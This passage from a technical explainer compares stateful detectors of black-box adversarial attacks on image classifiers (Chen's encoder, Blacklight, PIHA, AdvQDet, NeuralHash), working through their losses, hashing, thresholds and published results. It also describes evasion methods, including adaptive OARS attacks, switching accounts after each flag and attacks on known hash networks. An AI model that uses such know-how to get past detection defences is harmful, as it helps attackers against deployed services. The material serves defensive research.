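| A photograph and its shifted copy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A photograph and its rotated copy | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Two different photographs | 2 | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Two different photographs | 4 | 16 | 0 |

If a training step used the first and third pairs, the loss would be 6.25, nearly all of it from the two photographs whose embeddings are too close together. The next adjustment to the network would mostly move those embeddings apart. The slope of the second term is −2 times the distance, so the push is weakest when two different pictures have almost the same embedding, even though separating them matters most for detection.

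The alterations are fairly strong. Chen and colleagues set each one to an average L2 distance of 2.32 from the original image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For brightness, that is an average change of about 11 steps out of 255. For Gaussian noise, it is a standard deviation of about 0.04, at which the earlier estimate for Blacklight gives roughly one matching hash value out of 50. The encoder isn't trained to ignore other kinds of change. None of the eight alterations mirrors the picture, for example, so a mirrored copy may end up far from the original.

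### Averaging over the nearest queries

When a query arrives, the detector computes its embedding e, finds the k closest embeddings in that customer's history, and averages their distances:

D(e) = (1/k) · Σ ‖e − eᵢ‖, summed over the k nearest stored embeddings eᵢ

It flags the query if D(e) is below the similarity threshold. Chen and colleagues use k = 50.

Suppose the threshold is 1. A customer uploads the same photograph twice, and the other 49 nearest pictures in their history are unrelated, each at a distance of 4. The average is (0 + 49 × 4)/50 = 3.92, so the detector does not flag the second upload. An attacker has sent fifty noisy copies of one picture, each at a distance of 0.3 from the next query. The average is then 0.3, so the detector flags that query. Averaging tolerates an occasional repeat, which Blacklight would flag immediately because it checks only the closest match. However,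 the detector cannot flag anything before the 51st query.

### From a vector to bits

An embedding is a hash only in a loose sense, because it consists of real numbers rather than a short string of bits. Apple's NeuralHash converts the embedding into bits. Apple announced NeuralHash in 2021 as a way to recognise known images of child sexual abuse on customers' devices before they were uploaded to iCloud. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac and described how it works in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022).

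NeuralHash resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels and passes it through a network with 1.8 million parameters, which Apple also trained on positive and negative pairs. The network outputs a vector z of 128 numbers. The system multiplies z by a fixed 128-by-96 matrix, which amounts to measuring how far z extends along each of 96 fixed directions. It then writes a 1 for each result that is zero or more and a 0 for each negative one. The resulting 96 bits take up 12 bytes, while the vector would take up 512 bytes if each number takes four bytes. As with dHash, a program compares two codes by counting the bits that differ.

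A small example uses vectors of two numbers and the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). To measure a vector z along a direction, the program multiplies each number in z by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. For z = (2.0, 0.1), the result along (1, −1) is 2.0 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.9.

| Picture | Vector | Results along the four directions | Bits | Distance from A | Bits that differ from A |
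|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2.0, 0.1) | 2.0, 0.1, 2.1, 1.9 | 1111 | – | – |
| B, a noisy copy of A | (2.0, −0.1) | 2.0, −0.1, 1.9, 2.1 | 1011 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C, a different picture | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.6, 1.2, 2.8, 0.4 | 1111 | 1.17 | 0 |

B is much closer to A than C is, but C has the same bits as A and B does not. This is because a sign records only which side of a dividing line a vector falls on. B lies just across one of the lines from A, while C is well away from A but on the same side of every line.

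More bits make such errors rarer. If the directions are random, the probability that a bit differs between two vectors is θ/π, where θ is the angle between them in radians. The share of differing bits therefore gives an estimate of the angle, but a rough one with only 96 bits. A pair of vectors 18° apart should differ in about 10 of the 96 bits and a pair 26° apart in about 14, but each count typically varies by about three. About one time in five, the closer pair will differ in at least as many bits as the more distant one. The length of a vector also has no effect on its bits, so (20, 1) and (2.0, 0.1) have the same ones.

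This precision is enough for finding copies of known pictures. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, cite earlier findings that ordinary edits often change fewer than 10% of a perceptual hash's bits, while most pairs of distinct images differ in more than 30%. A threshold between 10% and 30% would therefore separate most copies from most unrelated pictures. Detecting similar queries is harder, as dHash's false positives on video frames showed.

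The two encoder-based query detectors described here, Chen's detector and AdvQDet (published by Wang, Chen and colleagues in 2024), compare embeddings as real-valued vectors, without converting them to bits. Blacklight and PIHA use hashes, but they compare whole hash values, so two values that differ in one bit count as a complete mismatch.

| Detector | Stored code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 256 real numbers | mean L2 distance to the 50 nearest |
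| AdvQDet | 512 real numbers | angle to the single nearest |
| Blacklight | up to 50 hash values of pixel windows | number of values shared |
| PIHA | one eight-bit code for each block of pixels | share of codes that agree |

The detector that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2026 is also a pixel-level system. It measures similarity by comparing randomly chosen windows of rounded pixel values, without an encoder.

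### Newer deep perceptual hashes

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared eight neural hashes for recognising copies of known pictures. They use different networks, and some produce bits while others produce a real-valued vector. DINOHash (2025) builds on features that a network learned without labels, SSCD is a descriptor made for detecting copied images, and HybridHash combines two network designs. C-PDNA and C-PDQ (2025) come from a method that trains a hash to resist small changes and then proves how large a change it can withstand.

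Sun and colleagues tried to alter pictures so that each hash no longer matched them to the originals. Someone attacking a query-similarity detector wants the same result, so these figures give some idea of how well a detector built on such a hash might resist attack. "Known network" means the attacker could calculate gradients through the hash, and "hidden network" means they could not. The collision rate is the share of unrelated pairs that the hash wrongly matched.

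| Hash | Missed after ordinary edits | Evaded, hidden network | Evaded, known network | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0.0% | 35.2% | 100% | 0.0% |
| DINOHash | 0.5% | 15.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| SSCD | 0.5% | 73.1% | 100% | 0.0% |
| ViT2Hash | 0.1% | 2.3% | 100% | 0.1% |
| C-PDNA | 0.8% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 5.9% |
| C-PDQ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.7% | 100% |

All six hashes almost always recognised a picture after compression, cropping or rotation, but an attacker who knew the network could nearly always evade them. Keeping the encoder secret is therefore very important, although SSCD performed poorly even when its encoder was secret.

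Sun and colleagues reduced the average success of attacks on a known network from 98.6% to 11.8% with two additions. One adds random noise to both pictures many times and takes a majority vote on whether they match. The other slightly alters each original before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are harder to disguise. A query-similarity detector could use the vote, though each comparison would take many network passes. It could not use the second addition, because it cannot alter customers' pictures before they send them.

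### AdvQDet: adapting a pretrained encoder

Chen's encoder was trained on small CIFAR-10 images, so a service that handles other images would need to train its own encoder. AdvQDet instead starts from CLIP, a large network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP produces useful embeddings for almost any image.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that CLIP's embeddings are sensitive to adversarial changes too faint to see. This makes the unmodified embeddings not ideal for a query-similarity detector, because queries from the same attack get dissimilar embeddings. The paper's detector uses this sensitivity to judge each image on its own, by comparing its embedding with those of a fixed set of text prompts.

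Wang, Chen and colleagues reduce it with adversarial contrastive prompt tuning. CLIP's image encoder receives a picture as a series of tokens, each a vector representing one patch of the image. The method adds 20 tokens, called the prompt, and adjusts only those, leaving CLIP's millions of parameters unchanged. Tuning takes 20 passes through ImageNet.

For each picture, the procedure makes two randomly altered views, for example by cropping. It then makes an attacked version of each view with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that follows the gradient in small steps. Here it takes five steps and may change each value by up to 8/255. The loss for two views i and j of one picture is

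ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The sum runs over the views in the batch, which come from many different pictures, and τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Suppose view i has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and of 0.2 and 0.1 to the two unrelated views in its batch, with τ = 0.5. The fraction, which excludes the comparison of i with itself, is 6.05/(6.05 + 1.49 + 1.22) = 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the similarity to the partner falls to 0.5, the fraction drops to 0.50 and the loss rises to 0.69. Chen's loss uses a fixed margin, whereas this one depends only on how much more similar the partner is than the other views in the batch.

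The full objective gives equal weight to the clean views and the attacked ones:

L = 0.5 · ℓ(clean i, clean j) + 0.5 · ℓ(attacked i, attacked j)

Wang, Chen and colleagues say this directly increases the similarity between clean and attacked images. But the formula pairs clean views only with each other, and attacked views only with each other, so any similarity between the two groups is an indirect effect. The detector needs that similarity whenever an attack starts from the original picture.

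AdvQDet stores the embeddings of all customers' queries together and flags a new query if its cosine similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.95 (an angle of about 18°) for the small images of CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, and 0.9 (about 26°) for larger images. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the service then repeat the answer it gave to the matching earlier query. An attacker learns nothing new from that answer, and an innocent customer who submits a near-duplicate will usually still get the right label.

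They tested seven attacks on five image collections, with these average results.

| Detector | Attacks that succeeded | Detected within 3 queries | Detected within 5 queries | Mean queries to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQDet | 0% | 97% | 99% | 2.66 |
| Blacklight | 1% | 49% | 50% | 27.12 |
| PIHA | 5% | 32% | 39% | 51.03 |

AdvQDet was the fastest, but the cut-off at five queries exaggerates its lead. Blacklight detected almost no runs of HSJA, QEBA or SurFree within five queries, but it detected them after 7 to 11 on average, and none succeeded. Blacklight's mean of 27 queries comes mostly from the Boundary Attack on the three collections of larger images, where it needed 238 to 297. Its mean over the other 32 combinations of attack and collection is about 5. AdvQDet made a practical difference against the Boundary Attack, detecting every run within three queries, while 3% to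 15% of runs on those three collections succeeded against Blacklight.

Wang, Chen and colleagues did not measure a false positive rate for AdvQDet. They plotted the average similarity of benign and attack queries, which shows a clear gap. But false positives come from the few benign pairs that are unusually similar, and these can't be seen in an average. They also argue theoretically that a better encoder can combine high detection with few false positives. That may be right, but the detection figures cannot confirm it, because a detector that flagged every query after the first would also detect 100% of attacks within three queries. For example, nobody evaded C-PDQ without knowing the network, but it also matched every pair of unrelated pictures. AdvQDet's thresholds are strict enough that it is unlikely to fail so completely, but its false positive rate on video frames or product photographs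 could still be high.

AdvQDet's results are more impressive against attackers who adapt to the detector. OARS (oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling) modifies existing attacks by adjusting the step size and replacing queries that the detector would flag. With OARS, six attacks succeeded in 37% to 100% of runs against Blacklight and in none against AdvQDet. Blacklight still flagged the OARS version of HSJA on CIFAR-10 after about seven queries, but every run went on to succeed. Against Chen's detector, 53% to 100% of the runs on CIFAR-10 succeeded. However, Wang, Chen and colleagues give that detector's threshold as 10, which is the square of the training margin, so they may not have run it as Chen's group intended.

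The AdvQDet paper also tested attackers who had a copy of CLIP without the prompt, and then attackers who had the complete tuned encoder. After each query, the attacker took ten gradient steps to make the next image look different to the encoder. AdvQDet still flagged a query within the first five in both cases, and attacks on the complete encoder took roughly 100 times as many queries to converge. In Sun and colleagues' tests, by contrast, attackers who knew the network nearly always evaded ordinary perceptual hashes. The tasks differ, though, because one disguised copy is enough to evade a perceptual hash, while an attacker facing AdvQDet must make many queries look different from one another and still learn from the classifier's answers.

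### What a learned comparison costs

Chen's method requires a new encoder for each kind of image. Li, Shan and colleagues could compare it with Blacklight only on CIFAR-10, the one collection for which Chen's group had shared an encoder. AdvQDet avoids this by using one encoder for all five collections, but tuning it takes a lot of computation. If the tuning uses all 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures, it needs about 256 million gradient calculations, based on 20 passes, two views per picture and five attack steps per view. The provider tunes the encoder only once, but Blacklight needs no training.

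Every query must pass through the encoder as well as the classifier. This adds little computation in Chen's system, whose encoder has only a few layers. CLIP is far larger than the network that classified CIFAR-10 pictures in the AdvQDet tests, so the detector there does much more computation than the classifier it protects. Wang, Chen and colleagues timed the search through stored embeddings but not the pass through CLIP.

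The codes are compact, taking about 1 kilobyte for Chen's 256 numbers and 2 kilobytes for AdvQDet's 512. Researchers disagree about whether they also protect customers' privacy. Struppek and colleagues found that even NeuralHash's 96 bits reveal something about a picture's content. Madden and colleagues tried to reconstruct pictures from three perceptual hashes. They had some success only with PhotoDNA, whose hashes are 1,152 bits long, and only on handwritten digits and faces, and the reconstructed faces were not recognisable. An embedding of 512 real numbers holds far more information than any of these hashes, so the failures with short hashes are weak evidence that embeddings protect privacy.

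Slow search looked like the most serious problem. Chen's detector took 12 seconds to check each query against a million stored ones, and that time grows in proportion to the number stored. Li, Shan and colleagues believe this is why the detector clears its history after each detection. If so, its low coverage results from the slow search and is weak evidence about the quality of the embeddings.

Much of the 12 seconds was probably avoidable. Comparing 256 numbers with a million stored vectors takes a few hundred million simple operations, which a desktop processor can do in well under a second. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared a 512-number vector with a million others on a graphics card in 8.29 milliseconds, or 2.63 milliseconds when the numbers were stored at half the precision. They checked every vector, so a store of a million doesn't need an approximate search.

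Large stores of vectors need approximate search. Wang, Chen and colleagues call the overhead manageable for a service with a million users, but their storage estimate assumes 100 queries per user, or 100 million vectors taking up about 190 gigabytes. At the measured speed, an exact search would take 0.25 to 0.8 seconds per query, and the vectors would not fit in the memory of the card they used. They mention several approximate methods but did not test them. One links each vector to its neighbours and follows the links towards the query, another compresses the vectors, and a third, locality-sensitive hashing, uses sign bits like those of NeuralHash.

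Sign bits could let the detector check only a small fraction of its stored vectors. As a rough calculation, suppose it sorts them into buckets by 16 sign bits and searches only the query's own bucket. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 agree on each bit with probability 0.90 and on all 16 with probability 0.18, so a single set of buckets would miss most matches at the threshold. With 20 sets, each using different random directions, the chance of finding the match rises to 98%. Unrelated vectors at right angles agree on all 16 bits with probability 1 in 65,536, so a million of them would add only about 300 candidates across the 20 sets. If unrelated pictures typically have a similarity of 0.5, there would be about 30,000 candidates, or about 3% of the store.

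Approximate search can therefore remove most of the computation spent on searching, but the service must still run each query through the encoder. Lee and colleagues point out that when a detector replaces a slow measure of similarity with a fast approximation, an attacker can look for queries that are close under the slow measure but distant under the approximation. Here, their embeddings would nearly coincide but fall into different buckets. A 2% chance of missing a match hardly matters when an attack leaves hundreds of similar queries in the store, but an attacker who knew the directions could produce misses deliberately. The service would therefore have to keep the directions as secret as Blacklight's salts.

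## Why do pixel-level and neural-feature detectors flag different queries?

Blacklight checks whether runs of pixel values in two pictures fall into the same bins at the same places. PIHA checks whether colour comparisons between neighbouring blocks give the same results in both. An encoder gives two pictures similar codes if they differ only in ways it was trained to ignore. A barely visible change may therefore leave one detector's code almost intact and completely alter another's.

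### One photograph, five changes

Suppose the query store holds a 32×32-pixel colour photograph from CIFAR-10 in which neighbouring pixels differ by 10 brightness steps on average. A customer then sends a slightly altered copy. The table gives estimates of how well each code of the copy would match the original's. Blacklight flags the copy if it shares more than 25 of 50 hash values with the original. PIHA, at the looser threshold of 0.8, flags it if at least 13 of 16 block codes agree. No simple formula predicts the distance between two embeddings, so the last column compares each change with the changes used to train Chen's encoder.

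| Change | Blacklight, matches out of 50 | PIHA, matches out of 16 | Chen's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 | 33: few values cross the edge of a bin | 15 or 16: the noise mostly cancels out within a block | Close: training included stronger noise |
| Brighter by 10 steps | Under 1: every value has a 20% chance of changing bin | 16: the hue stays the same | Close: training included changes of up to 23 steps |
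| Shifted right by one pixel | Under 1: every value meets a different secret offset | 10 to 12: each block swaps one of its seven columns | Probably close: training shifts went up to 0.45 pixels |
| Rotated by 3° | About 6: only the centre stays nearly still | 12 to 14: blocks near the edge change most | Close: training rotations went up to 3.2° |
| Next video frame, with a fixed camera | About 35: the background stays the same | About 14: most blocks stay the same | Close: training never separated successive frames |

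Blacklight's estimates rest on the chance that all 20 values in a window stay in their bins. PIHA's depend on how often a change reverses the comparison between two neighbouring blocks. Let D be the typical difference between the blocks' average hues, and e the typical amount by which the change alters that difference. If both quantities follow bell curves centred on zero and are independent of each other, then

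P(comparison reverses) = (1/π) · arctan(e/D)

Noise of 0.005 moves the hue of a pixel such as (200, 120, 80) by about 0.8°. Averaging over the 49 pixels of a block reduces this to 0.11°, so the hue difference between two blocks changes by about 0.16°. If D, the typical difference between two blocks, is 10°, the noise reverses 0.5% of comparisons. Each block code records eight comparisons, so it stays the same with probability 0.995⁸, or about 96%.

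A one-pixel shift has a much larger effect. Each block keeps six of its seven columns and takes the seventh from the block beside it. The new difference between two blocks is roughly 6/7 of the old one plus 1/7 of the difference between the blocks beside them. This makes e/D equal to 1/6, so about 5% of comparisons reverse and 65% of the codes stay the same, which is 10 out of 16, or 12 if blocks on the border have fewer real neighbours. Colours in photographs often change gradually across several blocks, which makes reversals rarer, so PIHA might flag the shifted copy of one picture and miss that of another.

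Rotating an image shifts each pixel by an amount that grows with its distance from the centre. A 3° rotation moves a pixel in the middle of one side by 0.84 pixels and the average pixel by 0.64. A few of Blacklight's hashes still match near the centre, where pixel values hardly change, but far too few to flag the rotated copy.

The video estimate assumes that a person who fills 30% of the picture moves by one pixel while everything else stays still. Blacklight's hashes then change for the windows that cover the person and still match for the rest. Real cameras also add noise, which at the level in the table's first row would reduce the 35 matches to about 23, just below the threshold. If the camera itself moved by a pixel, almost no hash values would match.

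Chen's detector would not flag a single one of these copies in isolation, because it averages the distance to the fifty nearest earlier queries. But a camera that records 25 frames a second produces 51 frames, enough for one query and fifty earlier ones, in about two seconds. Lee and colleagues' warning about security-camera stills therefore applies to both systems.

### Why the salt removes the tolerance to shifts

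Without the salt, Blacklight would tolerate shifts well. Each row of a CIFAR-10 picture contains 96 values, three per pixel. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right moves every value three places and pushes the last three values of each row out of the picture. The other 93 keep their order and contain 93 − 20 + 1 = 74 complete 20-value windows per row, or 2,368 of the 3,053 windows in the whole picture. These windows would still match because the detector compares hash values regardless of position, so the two fingerprints would share about 39 of their 50 values.

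A vertical shift would eliminate even fewer matches. Moving the picture down by one pixel moves everything 96 places along the line and removes only the bottom row, which leaves 2,957 complete windows, or 97%, and about 48 matches.

The salt gives each position its own offset, which stays in place when the picture moves. The example below uses five values, bins 50 wide and windows of three values.

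| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 30 | 80 | 130 | 180 | 225 |
| Shifted values | 5 | 30 | 80 | 130 | 180 |
| Original bins, no salt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shifted bins, no salt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Secret offsets | 10 | 45 | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| Original bins, with salt | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Shifted bins, with salt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

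Without the salt, the original has the windows 012, 123 and 234, and the shifted copy has 001, 012 and 123, so two of the three match. With the salt, the original has 022, 224 and 245, and the copy has 011, 113 and 134, so none match. The salt changes which bin a value falls into at each position, so 80 falls into bin 2 at the second position but into bin 1 at the third.

With random offsets, a value that moves to a new position has about a 19% chance of landing in the same bin. For a window of 20 values, the chance that all of them do is 0.19²⁰, effectively zero. A salted fingerprint can therefore match a shifted copy only through windows at the same position in both pictures. These windows match where the picture is smooth enough, because the shift replaces each value with a nearly equal one. In a clear sky where neighbouring pixels differ by one step, a window has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance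 of matching. With differences of 10 steps, the chance is 0.8²⁰, about 1%. To keep half its hash values, a picture would have to be smooth almost everywhere, with an average difference below about 1.7 steps.

The loss of shift tolerance also helps explain why the window step p matters so little. With a step of 10 and no salt, a window would match only if the shift moved it by a multiple of ten places, and a one-pixel shift moves it by only three. A longer step would therefore remove most of the shift tolerance, but the salt has already done that.

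Li, Shan and colleagues nevertheless found that Blacklight detected attacks whose queries had ordinary edits. They shifted each CIFAR-10 query by up to 10% of its width and height, rotated it by up to 10°, zoomed in by up to 10%, or did all three. They ran each of five attacks 20 times with each kind of edit, and Blacklight detected every run that would have succeeded without it.

This is compatible with the estimates above, because the test counted an attack as detected after a single flag. On a 32-pixel picture, a shift of up to 10% is at most three pixels in any direction, which allows only 7 × 7 = 49 different shifts if they are whole numbers of pixels. Two of the first nine or so queries will usually share the same shift, so they line up with the same offsets. Because one flag was enough, the test does not measure how many of the edited queries Blacklight flagged, which matters more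 when the service only rejects queries.

### An encoder's similarity comes from its training pairs

How much difference between images an encoder tolerates depends on its training examples. Chen's group treated two photographs of dogs as dissimilar. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) used almost the same network but treated two pictures from the same class as similar. Its encoder therefore learned to place different dogs close together, which could cause false positives when a customer uploads many pictures of one kind of object.

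Zheng and colleagues' encoder judged only 63% to 64% of the test pairs correctly, depending on picture size, but the detector built on it still flagged attacks nearly as often as its rules allowed. Queries from an ordinary attack are so alike that even a mediocre encoder can group them. Good results against such attacks are therefore weak evidence of how an encoder will handle edited queries or video.

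Studies of perceptual hashing also suggest that hand-written and learned hashes fail on different images. *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2023) reviews earlier tests in which compression barely affected several hand-written hashes, while mirroring, rotation and cropping affected them much more. The paper also cites a finding that images altered to defeat one family of hashes do not work well against the other, so combining the two may be more robust.

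A service could combine the two by flagging a query when either detector finds a match. Blacklight would be sensitive to tiny differences, while the encoder would tolerate brightness changes and rotations. The service would also flag every benign query that either detector wrongly flagged. If each detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign queries, together they would flag between 0.1% and 0.2%, depending on how many of those queries both flagged.

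A hash that tolerates too many differences between pictures can give unrelated pictures the same code. McKeown and Buchanan computed six kinds of hash for about a million Flickr photographs. One of them, ColourHash, records the overall distribution of colours in a picture, and three of its codes covered more than 60,000 of the photographs. PIHA also uses colour, but it records how the colours compare from block to block, so it should distinguish unrelated pictures much better.

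### The encoder against plain pixel distance

To test whether their encoder was worth using, Chen and colleagues compared their detector with a simpler one that measured the L2 distance between the images themselves. Both detectors averaged the distances from a new query to its fifty nearest earlier queries. They ran the NES attack and applied an ordinary image edit to each query before sending it. They set each type of edit to change the image by an average L2 distance of 2.32, then repeated three of the types at 5.10.

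| Edit | Average distortion | Queries in a successful attack | Flags with encoder | Flags with pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2.32 | 13,500 | 264 | 263 |
| Multiplying all values | 2.32 | 12,600 | 246 | 246 |
| Contrast | 2.32 | 11,200 | 219 | 219 |
| Brightness | 5.10 | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
| Multiplying all values | 5.10 | 25,700 | 504 | 88 |
| Contrast | 5.10 | 19,100 | 375 | 85 |

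When the edits introduced a distortion of 2.32, the encoder made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues explain that this was well below the pixel-distance threshold of 5.069, so the pixel-level detector still recognised the edited queries. At a distortion of 5.10, just above the threshold, the encoder produced many more flags. Chen and colleagues put the advantage at 6 to 8 times, but their table gives 8.0 times for brightness, 5.7 for multiplying all values and 4.4 for contrast.

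The encoder averaged about 51 queries per flag in every row, which is the fastest rate the detector's rules permit. At 2.32, pixel distance also reached this limit, so the test could not have shown a difference even if the encoder was much better. At 5.10, the encoder was still at the limit, while pixel distance needed between 225 and 408 queries per flag. The true advantage of the embeddings could therefore be larger than the ratios suggest.

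However, the choice of edits favoured the encoder, because its training had included all three kinds. At 5.10, the brightness changes and the multiplication were more than twice as strong as in training. The results therefore show that the encoder can cope with stronger versions of familiar edits, but not how it handles unfamiliar ones.

The encoder still has a clear practical benefit here, because the stronger edits left many queries too far apart for the pixel-distance detector while the classifier's answers remained useful to the attacker. NES succeeded in 37% to 43% of runs with these edits. Blacklight should also have difficulty with the brightness edits, but they should have little effect on PIHA.

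### Blacklight against eight attacks

The main evidence for Blacklight comes from unmodified attacks. Li, Shan and colleagues ran two versions of NES, one using scores and one using only labels, as well as the Boundary Attack, HSJA, QEBA and SurFree. They also ran ECO, which uses scores but searches a finite set of changes instead of estimating gradients, and Policy-Driven, which trains a network to choose HSJA's search directions. They tested these attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the traffic signs of GTSRB.

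Each attack started from 1,000 test images per dataset, or 500 for ImageNet, and had to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label. It stopped when it succeeded or reached 100,000 queries. The perturbation budget was 0.05 in most cases, because several attacks often failed with the usual 0.03. Blacklight detected every attack.

| Dataset | Coverage, seven attacks | Coverage, Boundary Attack | Mean queries to detection, seven attacks | Mean queries to detection, Boundary Attack |
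|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9–99.9% | 64.2% | 2–8 | 18 |
| GTSRB | 98.0–100% | 64.3% | 2–8 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.8–99.4% | 64.4% | 2–8 | 25 |
| ImageNet | 97.6–99.6% | 95.1% | 2–8 | 42 |

When the service rejected every query Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. This is strong evidence that Blacklight stops HSJA, which succeeded in 100% of undefended runs on CIFAR-10 and 99% on ImageNet. It is weaker evidence for the label-only version of NES, which succeeded in only 1% of undefended runs on MNIST and 20% on ImageNet, so most of its runs would have failed without Blacklight too.

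Detection is weakest against the Boundary Attack. Without a defence, the attack needed about 67,000 queries on ImageNet and 77,000 on GTSRB, yet coverage was 95% on the first and 64% on the second, so the attack's slow approach to the original image does not fully explain the difference between datasets. A longer run, with a limit of one million queries, raised coverage on every dataset, to between 69.7% and 76.3% on the three small-image datasets and 97.2% on ImageNet. The attack still never succeeded.

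If 36% of the queries also went unflagged in the CIFAR-10 runs with rejection, the attacker received about 36,000 answers in 100,000 attempts, while undefended attacks needed only about 6,000 queries on average. The attack probably failed because most rejections came in the later stage, when it needs answers for very similar images. Counting answered queries can therefore overestimate how much an attacker has learned.

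### Where the encoder's 2% comes from

In the first version of the Blacklight paper, from 2020, Li, Shan and colleagues reported coverage above 90% for Blacklight on every attack except Boundary, and below 2% for Chen's encoder-based detector. The later version reports similar figures for Chen's detector. A reader could easily conclude that pixel-level hashes recognise attack queries about fifty times as often as embeddings do.

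Most of that difference comes from bookkeeping. If a detector needs k stored neighbours and clears its store after every flag, it can flag at most one query in every k + 1. Zheng and colleagues write the limit for Q queries and D detections as

D ≤ ⌊Q / (k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean "round down". In their example, a detector with k = 3 receives ten queries. It stores the first three, can flag the fourth, and then starts again, so it can flag only the fourth and the eighth. Even if all ten queries are identical, its coverage cannot exceed 20%.

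With k = 50, the encoder system can flag at most one query in 51, or 1.96%, which is almost exactly the rate that Chen's group recorded for both NES and the Boundary Attack. Blacklight includes a trace of an attacker switching accounts, in which the encoder system flagged 6 of 328 queries, again the most it could, since 328/51 is about 6.4.

The same encoder would score very differently under different rules. The table is for a hypothetical perfect encoder that classifies every query in the 328-query trace as similar to all the earlier ones.

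| Rules | Flags | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty neighbours, store cleared after each flag | 6 | 1.8% |
| Fifty neighbours, one shared store that is never cleared | 278 | 84.8% |
| One neighbour, one shared store that is never cleared | 327 | 99.7% |

Blacklight uses the rules in the last row, except that it clears its store every day or two. Under the rules in the first row, Blacklight's coverage could not exceed 1.96% in a long attack.

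The published results for PRADA, an older system, support this explanation. PRADA was designed to detect customers trying to copy a model. It judges the distribution of distances between an account's queries and doesn't use an encoder. Li, Shan and colleagues found that it needed 111 to 115 queries to detect an attack. One flag in 111 queries is 0.9%, close to its measured coverage of 0.8% to 0.9%. Two quite different measures of similarity thus had very low coverage, in both cases because the attacker moved to a new account after each flag and the detector had to start again.

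Zheng and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of queries flagged by k + 1, so that a detector that flags as many queries as it can scores 100%. In one of their tests, an attacker sent 110,400 queries to adapt an object classifier to grading medical images of the eye. The detector flagged 1,810 of them, or 1.6%, which gives a score of 84%. Across their eight tests without a surrogate model, scores ranged from 83% to 97%.

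The same adjustment makes the encoder's comparison with Blacklight fairer. The last column shows Blacklight's unadjusted coverage on the same dataset.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Encoder system, coverage | Encoder system, share of its maximum | Blacklight, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 1.8% | 92% | 98.3% |
| NES with labels | 1.3% | 66% | 98.7% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 51% | 64.4% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 92% | 99.4% |
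| HSJA | 1.7% | 87% | 97.1% |
| QEBA | 1.6% | 82% | 96.9% |
| SurFree | 1.9% | 97% | 96.8% |
| Policy-Driven | 2.1% | 107% | 97.3% |

The encoder system now seems to perform fairly well against most attacks, though the two percentages do not measure the same thing. Its worst result is against the Boundary Attack, as is Blacklight's. This suggests that the cause is the attack, whose early queries are further apart, rather than a weakness specific to embeddings. The result for label-only NES is harder to explain, since Chen's group found that the detector performed at its limit against the same attack. The 107% for Policy-Driven is impossible under the stated rules, and rounding explains only part of the excess, so the researchers may have counted flags or accounts slightly differently.

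Even with the adjustment, Chen's complete system is not safe against an attacker with free accounts. At a score of 100%, the service still answers 50 of every 51 queries, so the Blacklight group's practical conclusion is sound under its assumptions. The low coverage is evidence against keeping a separate history for each account and clearing it after each flag, but it is weak evidence against the encoder.

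Which system looks adequate also depends on how the service responds to a flagged query. An HSJA attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier takes about 1,205 queries. The encoder system flags 1.7% of these queries, and Blacklight flags 97.1%. If the service bans an account for every flagged query, the attacker would lose about 20 accounts under the encoder system and about 1,170 under Blacklight, whose shared store still recognises the attack when the attacker switches accounts. If the service only rejects flagged queries, the encoder system withholds about 20 answers and the attacker still gets nearly 1,200.

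A fair test of the codes would give both detectors the same shared store, number of neighbours, clearing rule and response, and would set their thresholds to produce the same false positive rate on the same benign images. Changing Chen's k from 50 to 1 would also require a tighter threshold to keep false positives at 0.1%, because a benign query's nearest neighbour is closer than the average of its fifty nearest. The encoder might then miss some edited queries. Hooda and colleagues compared only Blacklight and PIHA across a range of false positive rates, and both use pixel-level hashes. AdvQDet's tests come closer, since that detector combines an encoder with a shared store and a single nearest neighbour, but they lack a false positive rate.

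## How is the similarity threshold set, and what does moving it change?

A looser threshold flags more benign queries as well as more attack queries, so designers usually decide first how many benign queries they are willing to flag, then choose the loosest threshold that stays within that limit. Hooda and colleagues point out that this method controls the false positive rate on the images tested but does not guarantee how many attack queries the detector will flag.

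### Calibrating on benign images

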